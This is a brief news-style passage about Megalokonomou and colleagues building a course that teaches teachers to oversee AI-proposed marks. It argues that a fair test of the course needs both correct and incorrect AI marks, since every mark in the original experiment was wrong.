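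Megalokonomou and her colleagues are developing a course for teachers on overseeing AI. "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong," she told Monash Business School, arguing that teachers need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail. A test of the course should include both correct and incorrect proposed marks. Every proposed mark in the original experiment was wrong, so a course that merely taught teachers to distrust AI would look like a success under the same conditions.
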